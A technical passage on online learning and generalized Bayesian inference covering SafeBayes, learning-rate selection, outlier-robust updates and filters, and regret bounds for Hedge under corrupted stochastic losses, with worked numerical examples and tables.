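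One algorithm can sometimes perform well under several losses at once. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) describes a 2009 result of Chernov and Vovk, in which one algorithm has regret of order log N to every expert even though a different loss applies to each. The losses must all be mixable, and proper in the sense that an honest probability forecast minimises the expected loss. A ticket purchase falls outside this class because it is a yes-or-no decision. Chernov and Vovk later combined constant regret under squared error with regret of order √T under zero-one loss, but their algorithm may submit a different forecast for each loss.

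The guarantee also depends on predicting with the mixture, and it can fail when a learner uses a single best estimate instead, as practitioners often do to save computation. Kakade and Ng show this for ridge regression, which predicts with the most probable parameter value and suffers half the squared error. Suppose the prior and noise variances are 1. For T rounds the input is 1/√T and the outcome is 1, which gradually pulls the estimate up to about √T/2. The next round has input 1 and outcome 0, so the learner predicts about √T/2 and adds about T/8 to its loss. Its total loss is about 3T/8, compared with T/4 for a fixed parameter of √T/2. The regret remains of order T even after the comparator's loss includes a penalty for its distance from the prior. Under log loss, the full mixture exceeds the same penalised comparator only by a term of order ln T. Its forecast for the unfamiliar input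 has a variance of 1.5 instead of 1, which reduces the loss from the large error. *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (2021) finds more generally that when the model is wrong, aggregated predictions typically have stronger guarantees than any method that must predict with a single member of the model.

The 2C rule assumes that corruption can change each loss by only a limited amount, but log loss is unbounded. If a hypothesis assigns probability zero to an outcome and a faulty sensor reports that outcome once, the hypothesis's posterior weight drops to zero and no later evidence can restore it. The regret bound still holds, but only because the hypothesis now has infinite loss on the corrupted record, so the bound guarantees nothing about the rounds in which the sensor worked. To limit this kind of damage, generalized posteriors modify Bayes'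 rule by raising the likelihood to a power η or replacing log loss with another loss.

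## Bayesian updating with a wrong model or outliers

As the example of the two coin hypotheses showed, a Bayesian learner can keep its log-loss regret small and still end up with bad beliefs and act badly on them. This can happen when the model is misspecified, meaning that the set of hypotheses does not contain the process generating the data, and the mismatch affects ordinary observations throughout. It can also happen when the model describes nearly all the data well but a few extreme observations distort the learner's beliefs. A common remedy for both problems is to give the data less weight. This can help with a misspecified model, but it does little against outliers if every observation loses the same share of its weight.

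### A wrong model without outliers

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, built a regression problem that looks harmless. Each data point is generated by first flipping a fair coin. On tails, the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/20. On heads, all inputs and the outcome are exactly zero. The learner considers linear models that use the first p inputs, for every p from 0 to 50, all of which assume constant noise variance.

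That assumption is the only mistake. The model class contains the true regression function, with p = 4, and the best hypothesis combines it with a noise variance of 1/40, the average of the two real variances. The data contain no outliers, since the points at zero lie exactly on the line that the learner should find.

Standard Bayes nevertheless did badly. As data came in, its posterior moved to models with more and more inputs. Up to about 100 observations, its average squared prediction error was about three times that of the best hypothesis, and its predicted errors were smaller than its actual errors. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data to do so with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. In a control experiment with constant noise and no points at zero, standard Bayes performed very well, and the additional inputs made no difference.

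Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. The effect persisted on a smaller scale when the easy points had a little variance, so it does not depend on the exact zeros. Several standard methods of choosing p, including cross-validation, also had severe problems on these data.

### Good log loss from poor hypotheses

The log-loss guarantee held throughout the experiment. In a run that Grünwald and van Ommen examined closely, the mixture's total log loss after about 90 observations was more than 30 below that of the best single hypothesis. They call such a lead hypercompression. If the model and prior were right, a lead that large over a hypothesis drawn from the prior would have a probability of at most e^(−30).

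This is possible because a mixture of hypotheses can have a shape that no single hypothesis has. Each hypothesis has one noise variance for all inputs. In the mixture, the candidate lines nearly coincide when the inputs are zero, so the forecast there can be very narrow. At other inputs the lines spread apart and the forecast is wider. The mixture therefore behaves like a model whose noise varies with the input.

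A rough calculation shows how this can lower the total log loss even with a bad regression line. Suppose a forecaster uses one tenth of the best hypothesis's variance at the zero points and the same variance as that hypothesis elsewhere. Its log loss is then lower by ½ ln 10, or about 1.15, at each zero point. Suppose also that its poor line doubles the expected squared error at the other points from 0.05 to 0.1, which raises its expected log loss by 1.00 at each of them. For each pair of one zero point and one other point, its expected log loss is still 0.15 lower than the best hypothesis's, despite twice the squared error.

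The same effect misdirects the posterior. By the chain rule, the total posterior weight of the 50-input hypotheses is proportional to their total prior weight times the product of the probabilities that their mixture assigned to each successive outcome. The group therefore gains weight when its mixture has low log loss, even if every member predicts badly alone. For a single hypothesis with noise variance σ², the expected log loss is the expected squared error divided by 2σ², plus ½ ln(2πσ²). A log loss close to the best possible therefore implies a good squared error for a single hypothesis, but not for a mixture.

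Hypercompression cannot occur if the model already contains every mixture of its members. In regression this would mean allowing the noise to follow any mixture of Gaussians, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. Bayesian updating needs a repair when the goal is to predict under squared error or to identify the relevant inputs, but not when only log loss matters, as in data compression.

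### The generalized posterior

A generalized posterior introduces a learning rate η into Bayes' rule:

weight of θ ∝ prior(θ) × likelihood(θ)^η.

With η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. More generally, the likelihood term can be replaced with exp(−η × total loss of θ) for any loss, which makes the update identical to Hedge with a prior.

The simplest case in which η should be below 1 is estimating a Gaussian mean while assuming the wrong variance. Suppose the learner assumes a variance of 1 and the true variance is 4. With a flat prior, the ordinary posterior after n observations has a standard deviation of 1/√n, but the sample mean at its centre has a standard deviation of 2/√n. The learner's 95 per cent interval therefore contains the true mean only 67 per cent of the time. Setting η = 1/4 corrects this exactly, because the ordinary posterior gives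 each observation four times the weight it should have.

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) describes a more general criterion from Grünwald and van Ommen's work. For each hypothesis, the criterion takes the ratio of its likelihood for one observation to that of the best hypothesis, raises the ratio to the power η, and averages the result under the true distribution. If this average is at most 1 for every hypothesis, η is small enough. The generalized posterior then equals the ordinary posterior of an artificial model that does contain the truth. In the Gaussian example, the criterion also gives η ≤ 1/4. Applying it directly requires knowing the true distribution, so in practice the learner has to choose η from the data.

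### SafeBayes

Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm chooses η by sequential prediction:

1. Pick a grid of candidate rates. Grünwald and van Ommen used 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8) in their main experiment.
2. For each candidate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the generalized posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Compute every hypothesis's log loss on the new observation, average these losses under that posterior, and add the result to the candidate's total.
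4. Choose the candidate with the lowest total, or the largest such candidate if there is a tie.

The third step scores a hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior rather than scoring the mixture. Scoring the mixture, though more obviously Bayesian, selects a rate close to 1 because hypercompression makes the mixture score well. A randomly drawn hypothesis cannot have a lower expected log loss than the best hypothesis in the model, so its score can be close to the best only if the posterior puts most of its weight on good hypotheses.

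Each candidate's total is its mix loss plus its mixability gap, the two quantities in the analysis of Hedge. The mix loss falls as η rises, because the prior matters less. In the regression experiment, the gap rose sharply at around η = 0.5, and SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 in most runs of 100 observations. Its posterior soon settled on the right number of inputs. SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment to reach the same error, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. With a correct model, SafeBayes was slightly worse than standard Bayes in this experiment.

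In 2012, Grünwald proved a guarantee for the method when the data are independent draws from one distribution. If the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses near the best one and the ratio between any two likelihoods is bounded, the average of the successive posteriors concentrates on the best hypothesis. These ratios are unbounded in Gaussian regression, so the theorem does not cover the experiment that made SafeBayes well known. It also gives no regret bound for adversarial data.

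### Other rules for choosing η

Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other rules for choosing η. Holmes and Walker's rule sets η so that the learner expects to gain as much information from an observation as it would if the model were true. Lyddon, Holmes and Walker's rule matches the posterior's spread in large samples to that of a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by reweighting the data. Syring and Martin's rule, generalized posterior calibration, draws new data sets from the observed one and adjusts η until their 95 per cent credible regions contain the original estimate 95 per cent of the time.

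The comparison used linear regression with four coefficients and noise that depended on the first input. In the most severe case, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for the lowest 5 per cent of that input's values, 0.10 for the middle 90 per cent and 1 for the top 5 per cent. Each result is an average over 1,000 simulated data sets.

| Rule | Mean η, n = 100 | Coverage | Mean η, n = 400 | Coverage |
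|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Lyddon, Holmes and Walker | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

Coverage is the share of data sets in which the nominal 95 per cent region contained the true coefficients. Syring and Martin's rule did best, as expected, because it targets coverage directly, although Wu and Martin note that it has no formal proof. The estimated coefficients had the same error under all four rules, so η affected only the learner's uncertainty here. Heavy-tailed noise caused much less trouble, and three of the rules had coverage of 94 to 97 per cent.

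No choice of η helps if the posterior concentrates around the wrong value. Wu and Martin also fitted a logistic regression with the wrong curve to estimate how much a medical measurement must improve before patients notice. In the worst case with 400 patients, coverage was between 23 and 29 per cent under every rule for choosing η. They then replaced the likelihood with a loss that counts how often a threshold disagrees with the patients' reports. Coverage rose to 96 per cent with Syring and Martin's rule and 62 per cent with SafeBayes. Most of the improvement came from the new loss, whose minimiser is the quantity of interest.

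A more recent rule for choosing η can fail because its choice does not always depend on the data. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024) proposed simulating data from the fitted model and choosing the smallest η at which the real data do not look too unlikely by comparison. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (Le, 2026) proved that this cannot work for Gaussian linear regression with the usual uninformative priors. If the noise variance is known, the check gives the same result for every η. If it is unknown, the result depends on η, the sample size and the number of coefficients, but not on the observations, and the rule typically picks the smallest value on the grid. In Le's simulations this made 90 per cent prediction intervals 1.5 to 1.9 times too wide, and they covered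 97 to 99 per cent of outcomes. The proof does not extend to informative priors or to the complex language model for which Zafar and Nicholls reported promising results.

Le recommends choosing η by calibration or by predictive performance on held-out data, citing Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference*, for the latter. However, *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) showed that in moderate to large samples all values of η in a fixed range give almost identical forecasts, even if the model is wrong, so held-out performance has no clear optimum. The proof requires the posterior to concentrate around the best hypothesis. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, with up to 50 coefficients and 100 observations, the posterior had not yet concentrated, and η made a large difference.

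### A single extreme observation

Outliers are a different problem, which is easiest to see with two hypotheses about the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. One puts the mean at 0, the other at 1. An observation x shifts the log odds in favour of mean 1 by

x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 0.5.

Suppose the mean is really 0 and a faulty sensor reports 50. The log odds move by 49.5 in favour of the wrong hypothesis. An ordinary observation moves them back by 0.5 on average, so the learner needs about 99 ordinary observations to cancel the error. Cancelling a reading of 500 would take about 999.

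Raising the likelihood to the power 0.1 reduces the shift from the outlier to 4.95, but it also reduces the average correction to 0.05, so the learner still needs 99 observations to correct the wrong belief. It is less overconfident in the meantime, with odds of about 140 to 1 for the wrong mean instead of more than 10²¹ to 1.

A faster recovery requires a rule that treats large shifts differently from small ones. The crudest such rule clips each observation's shift at ±2, which shortens the recovery to about four observations.

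Another option is a likelihood with heavier tails, such as a Student-t distribution, which gives extreme values more probability. With three degrees of freedom, the shift in log odds peaks at 1.14 when x = 2.3 and shrinks for larger x. A reading of 50 is almost equally improbable under both hypotheses, so it shifts the log odds by only 0.08.

Robust divergences change the loss but keep the Gaussian model. If a hypothesis assigns density f(x) to an observation x, a standard example replaces the log loss −ln f(x) with −f(x)^β/β plus a term that does not depend on x. Unlike log loss, this loss levels off as f(x) approaches zero. With β = 0.5, an observation of 50 has practically no effect.

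| Update | Shift from x = 50 | Average shift from an ordinary observation | Ordinary observations needed to undo the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 49.5 | −0.50 | 99 |
| Likelihood to the power 0.1 | 4.95 | −0.05 | 99 |
| Shift clipped at ±2 | 2 | −0.47 | about 4 |
| Student-t likelihood, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.08 | −0.36 | fewer than 1 |
| Divergence-based loss, β = 0.5 | almost 0 | −0.16 | fewer than 1 |

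The third column shows the drawback of this protection. With the divergence-based loss, the learner gets less than a third as much evidence from each ordinary observation as it would with Bayes' rule.

### Weighted filters for streaming data

Student-t likelihoods usually have no simple formula for the posterior, which is a disadvantage when readings arrive quickly. Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, keep the Gaussian formulas and give each observation its own power. They start from the Kalman filter, the standard Bayesian method for tracking a hidden quantity through Gaussian noise. Their version raises the likelihood of each reading to a weight that depends on the prediction error. One choice is

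weight = 1 / (1 + error²/c²),

where c sets how large an error the learner tolerates. The only change to the filter's equations is to divide the noise variance by the weight, so the computing time is of the same order.

With a predicted value of 0, a prediction variance of 1, a noise variance of 1 and c = 2, a reading of 50 moves the ordinary filter's estimate to 25. It also halves the variance, as any reading would, so a nonsensical measurement makes the estimate more certain. The weighted filter's estimate moves by 0.08 and its variance hardly changes. No reading can move that estimate by more than 0.71 in this step, but a typical reading of 1 still moves it by 0.44, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary filter. Duran-Martin and colleagues tested the method on object tracking, high-dimensional chaotic systems and the online training of neural networks. They report that it matched or outperformed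 other robust filters with much less computation.

Formally, an update has bounded influence if replacing a single reading can change the posterior by no more than some constant, however extreme the replacement is. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior computed with the original reading and the one computed with the replacement. The ordinary Kalman filter does not have this property. The weighted filter does if its weight is bounded and shrinks at least as fast as one over the square of the reading.

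*Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that keep a library of regimes, such as calm and turbulent markets, and can add a new regime when none of the old ones fits. It proves that a single outlier can have unlimited influence on these learners even if the parameter update within each regime is robust. A new regime has a wider forecast than the existing ones, so a huge error is more likely under it. If an old regime has a forecast variance of 2 and a new one has 10, an error of 50 shifts the log odds by about 500 in favour of creating a new regime.

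Yiu and colleagues wait for a short batch of observations before using weighted likelihoods to decide on regimes. This reduced the one-step forecast error by up to 67 per cent compared with competing online Bayesian methods in tests on financial order-book data, hourly electricity demand and a synthetic system. Larger batches also delay the detection of real changes, and they regard some delay as unavoidable for a robust method.

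### Bounded influence and bounded regret

Low regret and bounded influence do not imply each other. A learner that ignores all data is not influenced by any observation, but it can have very large regret. Bayes' rule has a log-loss regret of at most ln(1/π) relative to a hypothesis with prior weight π, but it does not limit how much a single observation can influence the posterior.

In the Gaussian example, that regret bound does not prevent large regret on the ordinary rounds, because it limits only total regret. If the outlier comes first and the two hypotheses start with equal weight, total regret stays below ln 2. In the outlier round, the mixture's loss is almost 49 lower than that of the correct hypothesis, because half its weight is on the hypothesis closer to 50. Over the ordinary rounds, its loss is about 49.5 higher than that of the correct hypothesis. This difference is its inlier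 regret, and it grows with the size of the outlier.

Heavy-tailed likelihoods give both guarantees for a finite list of hypotheses. The update is still Bayes' rule, so the log-loss regret against the heavy-tailed hypotheses is at most ln(1/π). If no observation can shift the log odds between two hypotheses by more than B, the mixture can gain at most B on the comparator in each outlier round. With k outliers, the inlier regret is then at most

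ln(1/π) + kB.

For the two Student-t hypotheses above, this is 0.69 + 1.14k, whatever the size of the outliers.

A generalized posterior with a fixed η below 1 keeps a log-loss guarantee if the learner forecasts with the mixture. Its regret against a hypothesis with prior weight π is at most ln(1/π)/η, which for ten equally weighted hypotheses and η = 0.1 is 23, compared with 2.3 for η = 1. With Gaussian hypotheses, an outlier's influence on the posterior remains unlimited. Divergence-based losses are bounded if the model's densities are. Hedge's regret bound of order √T then applies to a finite list of hypotheses, provided the learner tunes η to the range of the losses and follows a hypothesis drawn from its weights. That bound applies to regret in the divergence-based loss, not in log loss.

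The robustness theorems for weighted filters limit the influence of outliers. For a fixed parameter and a finite list of hypotheses, the proof for Bayesian mixtures also gives a regret bound if the weights lie between 0 and 1: the sum over rounds of weight × (mixture's log loss − comparator's log loss) is at most ln(1/π). However, the weights depend on the learner's own forecasts, so if those are far off, good data look like outliers and get little weight. Suppose the filter in the example tracks a constant whose true value is 50, and every reading is exactly 50. The ordinary filter reduces its error from 50 to 5 in nine readings, while the weighted one takes about 570. Gradient filtering, which handles outliers of unlimited size in general convex problems, sets its threshold differently and has a bound on inlier regret.

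### Whether the result is still a probability

Critics object that a generalized posterior is no longer a conditional probability. Bayes' rule follows from a joint distribution over hypotheses and data, and a likelihood raised to a power does not generally define such a distribution. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that the resulting forecasts violate the product rule.

A learner with η = 0.5 starts with two equally likely hypotheses about a coin, with heads probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Before the first toss, it assigns probability 0.29 to two heads in a row. It also assigns 0.5 to heads on the first toss and, after seeing heads, 0.542 to heads on the second, which multiply to 0.271. An opponent who knows the rule can sell the learner a ticket that pays 1 on two heads for 0.29, reproduce the payoff for 0.271 by betting with the learner one toss at a time, and keep the difference of 0.019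 however the coin lands.

Wu and Martin summarise the decision-theoretic reply, which Bissiri, Holmes and Walker published in 2016. If no hypothesis in the model is true, there is no true parameter to assign a conditional probability to. The learner instead looks for the parameter with the lowest expected loss, and its prior describes beliefs about where that parameter lies. A sensible update should give the same result whether the data arrive all at once or in batches. The exponential form does, because the losses in the exponent add up. The resulting posterior is also the distribution that minimises η times the expected total loss plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, so it balances fit to the data against departure from earlier beliefs. The update needs a learning rate because multiplying the loss by a constant changes the posterior without changing which parameter is best.

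This reply justifies the form of the update but does not determine η, and it does not protect a learner who actually bets at the quoted odds. Grünwald and van Ommen defend departing from standard Bayes on practical grounds. Standard Bayes uses one posterior for every task, which makes sense for someone who trusts the model in every respect, whereas a generalized posterior can be fitted to the one task for which the model is adequate. The update can also be read as closer to ordinary conditioning. McLatchie and colleagues cite Miller and Dunson's argument that raising the likelihood to a power approximates Bayes' rule when the learner conditions on the data being near the recorded values rather than exactly equal to them. A more radical alternative represents the belief as a credal set, a closed convex set of distributions.

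Bissiri, Holmes and Walker's argument does not cover weighted filters, because each weight depends on the preceding forecast. The order of the readings can therefore change the estimate. In the example with c = 2, if the tracked quantity is constant, a reading of 4 followed by a reading of 0 gives an estimate of 0.38, while the reverse order gives 0.36.

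## Random losses with limited corruption

When most of the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a learner can do much better than Hedge's worst-case bound of √(T ln N/2), even if an adversary alters some of the losses. The improvement depends on the gap Δ, the corruption level C and whether regret is measured on clean or corrupted losses. In this section the learner sees the losses of all N experts, and regret means expected regret against the expert with the lowest mean loss before corruption.

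### Why a gap makes regret independent of T

On random losses, regret builds up in two phases. After t rounds the best expert leads every other expert by at least Δt on average, while luck can shift the leads by about √(t ln N). The lead outgrows the luck after roughly ln N/Δ² rounds, which is 230 rounds for 10 experts and a gap of 0.1. Until then the learner cannot reliably tell which expert is best, but the worst-case bound for so short a game limits its regret to the order of

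√((ln N/Δ²) × ln N) = ln N/Δ.

In the second phase, the weight on the other experts has to shrink quickly. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* proves that it does under decreasing Hedge, which uses learning rate 2√(ln N/t) in round t. The rate falls as 1/√t, but the lead grows as t, so their product grows as √t. Once the lead is at least half its average size, each other expert's weight is at most exp(−Δ√(t ln N)). These weights have a finite sum over infinitely many rounds, so the second phase adds at most another term of order ln N/Δ. The paper proves a regret bound of (4 ln N + 25)/Δ for every T, or 342 in the example. It also shows that no algorithm can improve the order, because every learner has regret of at least ln N/(256Δ) on some distribution with gap Δ, if N ≥ 4, Δ < 1/4 and the game is not very short.

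Hedge with a fixed learning rate tuned to the horizon does not have this property. Suppose one of 10 experts always loses 0 and the others always lose 1. Over a million rounds, the tuned rate is 0.0043, and the learner shifts weight away from the nine bad experts so slowly that its regret is about 536. Decreasing Hedge starts with a high rate and has a regret of about 1.8. The doubling trick also lacks the property, because each restart returns weight to the bad experts.

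Decreasing Hedge can still be slow when the gap is small and the losses have little noise. If the nine other experts always lose 0.001 instead of 1, one round is enough to identify the best expert, and Follow-the-Leader has regret below 0.001. Decreasing Hedge has regret above 500 over a million rounds, because its learning rate is set for noisier losses. Versions that tune the rate to the observed variation in the losses avoid most of this regret.

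### Best of both worlds

A best-of-both-worlds algorithm has regret of order ln N/Δ if the losses are independent draws with a gap Δ, and of order √(T ln N) on any losses. It needs no advance information about which case applies. Decreasing Hedge is one such algorithm.

The two guarantees cover the extremes but provide little information about the cases between them. If an adversary alters ten rounds in a million, the losses are no longer independent draws from one distribution, so the first guarantee no longer applies. The second still holds, but it gives the same bound as if the adversary had chosen the losses in all million rounds.

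A few bad rounds can do lasting damage to a learner that performs well on random losses. Amir and colleagues compared two ways of lowering Hedge's learning rate. Decreasing Hedge multiplies an expert's total past loss by the current rate. A form of online mirror descent instead multiplies each loss by the rate at the time it occurred, so early losses permanently count for more. Without corruption, both versions have regret independent of T, and the mirror-descent version did slightly better in their simulations.

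Suppose two experts have a gap of 0.1, and the adversary gives the better one a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0 in each of the first 100 rounds. Under decreasing Hedge, the better expert trails by 100 after those rounds and regains 0.1 per round on average, so it catches up around round 1,100. Mirror descent with rates proportional to 1/√t applies its highest rates to the corrupted rounds, so the better expert catches up only around round 10,600. Amir and colleagues proved that the regret of this version is at least of order C/Δ unless its rate is tuned to the corruption.

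### The self-bounding constraint

Bounding the regret on mixed data requires some property that survives corruption. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, introduced one for bandit problems, and Ito applied it to experts. Let Q be the expected weight that the learner places on experts other than the best one, added up over all rounds. The losses satisfy a self-bounding constraint if, for every learner,

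regret ≥ ΔQ − C.

Purely random losses satisfy the constraint with C = 0, because each unit of weight on a worse expert adds at least Δ to the expected regret. Corruption of total size C changes the regret by at most 2C, so the regret on the corrupted losses is at least ΔQ − 2C. Corrupted random losses therefore satisfy the constraint with 2C in place of C, which changes only the constants in what follows.

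In the earlier example with 1,000 rounds, the learner followed the worse expert in 100 rounds and the gap was 0.2, so ΔQ was 20. The corruption level was 28, so the constraint requires a corrupted-loss regret of at least 20 − 56 = −36. The actual regret was −28, which satisfies the constraint.

The constraint covers more than corrupted draws from one distribution. It holds with C = 0 if the experts' mean losses change arbitrarily over time but the gaps between them stay fixed. It also holds for arbitrary losses with Δ = 1 and C = 2T, since regret can never be below −T. One theorem about the constraint can therefore cover everything from random to adversarial data, and the learner does not need to know Δ, C or the best expert.

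### Ito's bound

The constraint gives a lower bound on regret in terms of Q. The argument combines this with an upper bound, also in terms of Q, that holds for any losses.

In each round, take the variance of the experts' losses under the learner's weights, and let V be the sum of these variances. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz proved in 2007 that Hedge, with a learning rate tuned to the V accumulated so far, has a regret of at most

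4√(V ln N) + 2 ln N + 1/2.

A variance is never larger than the average squared distance from some other reference point. Ito uses the best expert's loss as that point. The best expert itself is then at distance zero and every other expert is at distance at most 1, so the variance in a round is at most the weight off the best expert. Hence V is on average at most Q, and without the constants and the lower-order terms

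regret ≤ √(Q ln N).

A round adds almost nothing to this limit when the learner has nearly all its weight on the best expert, whereas in the standard analysis of Hedge every round adds the same amount.

Putting the two limits together gives a quadratic inequality in √Q:

ΔQ − C ≤ √(Q ln N).

Its solution is

√Q ≤ [√(ln N) + √(ln N + 4ΔC)] / (2Δ) ≤ √(ln N)/Δ + √(C/Δ),

where the second step uses the fact that the square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots. Multiplying by √(ln N) turns this into a bound on the regret:

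**regret ≤ ln N/Δ + √(C ln N/Δ).**

The new term comes from the first of the two phases. The best expert's lead grows by Δ per round, so corruption of size C can cancel it for about C/Δ rounds. During those rounds the learner is effectively playing an adversarial game, with worst-case regret of order √((C/Δ) ln N). After that, the best expert moves ahead and stays ahead.

Ito proved a bound of the same order for decreasing Hedge, which does not track V. That algorithm also retains its worst-case bound, so its regret is at most of the order of the smaller bound. The two bounds are of the same order when C is of order ΔT, which is enough corruption to erase the gap for the entire game.

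Ito regards the result as the first theoretical evidence that these algorithms withstand corruption better than Follow-the-Leader. An adversary can use its corruption budget to make two experts alternate in the lead for the first C rounds, as in the earlier example where Follow-the-Leader failed. Follow-the-Leader then has regret of about C/2 on the corrupted losses of those rounds, while Hedge has regret of order √C.

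### How the adversary forces this regret

Ito's lower bound has the same order, so under the same assumption no algorithm can improve the √(C ln N/Δ) dependence on C by more than a constant factor.

The adversary in the proof narrows the gap instead of reversing it. When C is at least ln N/Δ, it reduces the gap from Δ to

Δ′ = √(Δ ln N/C)

for the first C/Δ rounds, then leaves the losses alone. Each of those rounds costs the adversary Δ − Δ′, so the total is less than C. The value of Δ′ is chosen so that ln N/Δ′² equals C/Δ. The narrowed phase therefore lasts just about as long as a learner needs to identify the best expert at that gap, and the lower bound for random losses forces a regret of order ln N/Δ′ = √(C ln N/Δ).

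With 10 experts, a gap of 0.1 and C = 10,000, the adversary lowers the gap to 0.0048 for 100,000 rounds, which uses about 9,520 of its budget. Ignoring constants, this forces a regret of 480. Setting the gap to zero would be less effective, because the learner has no regret on the corrupted losses if all experts are equally good, while too wide a gap makes the best expert easy to identify.

The argument requires a single best expert. If two experts tie for the lowest mean loss, Δ is zero and the bound is infinite, even though splitting weight between them adds no expected loss. Ito had shown that ties are not a problem for one bandit algorithm, but left open whether the same technique works for experts.

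### Clean regret still grows with C

Amir and colleagues' bound of ln N/Δ + C on clean regret is also tight. An adversary can hide which option is better, as in the earlier example with swapped rewards, so that the learner has regret of order C on the true losses but not on the altered ones.

This does not require a large gap. With two experts and a gap of 0.1, the adversary can make the experts look equal by changing the mean losses by only 0.1 per round, so a budget of C = 100 lasts for 1,000 rounds. In each of these rounds, the learner puts half its weight on the worse expert, which adds 0.05 to its regret. The total is 50, or C/2.

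The upper bound has a short proof when the learner knows Δ. It runs Hedge with the fixed rate η = Δ/2. A standard inequality bounds the corrupted-loss regret by ln N/η + ηQ. The clean regret is at most 2C higher, and it is also at least ΔQ, so Q can be replaced by clean regret/Δ:

clean regret ≤ 2 ln N/Δ + 2C + ½ × clean regret.

Moving the last term to the left gives the bound 4 ln N/Δ + 4C. For 10 experts and a gap of 0.1, the bound is 92 without corruption and 492 at C = 100. Amir and colleagues proved a bound of the same order for decreasing Hedge, which can be run without knowing Δ or C.

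The choice of measure matters most when corruption is heavy. At C = 10,000, Ito's bound is 503 without its constants, while the clean bound is 10,023. If clean regret is the right measure, the learner may be thousands of units behind the best expert, and a gap between that expert and the others hardly helps.

### What the bounds amount to in numbers

The next table evaluates the bounds on corrupted-loss regret for 10 experts, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds. The second column leaves out all constants. The other two columns use the constants that Ito proved, with 2C in place of C, which is necessary for corrupted losses.

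| Corruption level C | ln N/Δ + √(C ln N/Δ) | Proven, decreasing Hedge | Proven, Hedge tuned to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 2,303 | 426 |
| 100 | 71 | 2,981 | 651 |
| 10,000 | 503 | 9,089 | 3,090 |

Hedge tuned to this horizon has a regret of at most 1,073 on any losses. The second column suggests a large improvement on this at C = 100 and a factor of about two at C = 10,000, but the theorem for decreasing Hedge does not establish either. Its first term alone is 100 ln N/Δ, or 2,303, more than double the worst-case figure. The learning rate used in that theorem has a larger worst-case bound, 2,146 at this horizon, but even without corruption the theorem improves on that rate's worst-case bound only after about 1.15 million rounds. The theorem shows how regret scales with Δ and C, but its numerical bound is not useful at this horizon.

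The version tuned to V has useful constants when there is little corruption. Its bounds of 426 and 651 are well below the worst-case bound of 1,073, but by C = 10,000 the worst-case bound is better. On uncorrupted losses, decreasing Hedge has an even lower proven bound of 342. The constants in Amir and colleagues' proof for an unknown gap are much larger, and give a clean regret bound of about 40,000 even at C = 0.

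These are upper bounds, and actual regret may be far lower. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* simulated ten experts with a gap of 0.1 and found that the regret of decreasing Hedge was small, stopped growing, and was close to that of Follow-the-Leader. The lower bound for the same case, ln N/(256Δ), is only 0.09, so the upper and lower bounds are far apart.

### Corruption in convex optimization

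Ito asked whether a square-root dependence on C is also possible in online convex optimization, where the learner picks a point from a continuous convex set and the losses are convex functions. Sachs, Hadiji and colleagues (2023) showed in *Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* that it is possible when the expected loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually from point to point.

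In their model, an adversary picks a distribution in every round and the loss function is a draw from it. The regret bound depends on two properties of these distributions. One is σ², the average variance of the gradients. The other is the drift, the largest change in the mean gradient from one round to the next. If D is the diameter of the set and L measures the smoothness, the expected regret is of order

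Dσ√T + D√(sum of squared drifts) + LD².

Corruption affects the regret through the drift. If the gradients have length at most G and the adversary changes them by C in total, no single change can exceed 2G, so the sum of the squared changes is at most 2GC. The corruption therefore adds a term of order D√(GC) to the regret, which, as in Ito's bound, is measured on the corrupted losses.

The random part of the regret still grows as √T, unlike in the case of experts, because a continuous set generally contains points arbitrarily close to the best one, so no gap separates it from the rest. The improvement over the worst case comes from low noise. With D = G = 1, σ = 0.1 and a million rounds, and ignoring constants and the smoothness term, the random part is 100 and corruption of 10,000 adds another 100. The worst-case bound, DG√T, is 1,000. Sachs and colleagues also proved a lower bound that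 matches their upper bound for every combination of variance and drift. If the expected losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the dependence on T improves to log T.

Later results on neighbouring problems have a term linear in the amount of corruption instead. *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization* (2025) removes the limit on the size of the set, so the comparator u can be any point. If the learner knows G, its regret is of order ‖u‖G(√T + k) up to logarithmic factors, where k measures the corruption, and a lower bound matches this. If G is unknown, the bound has an extra term of (‖u‖² + G²)k. *Constrained Online Two-stage Stochastic Optimization* (Jiang, 2023) studies a learner that sets a budget in each round, observes the demand and then allocates resources, subject to limits on the long-run averages. With W corrupted rounds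 the regret is of order W + √T, and no algorithm can avoid the term W.

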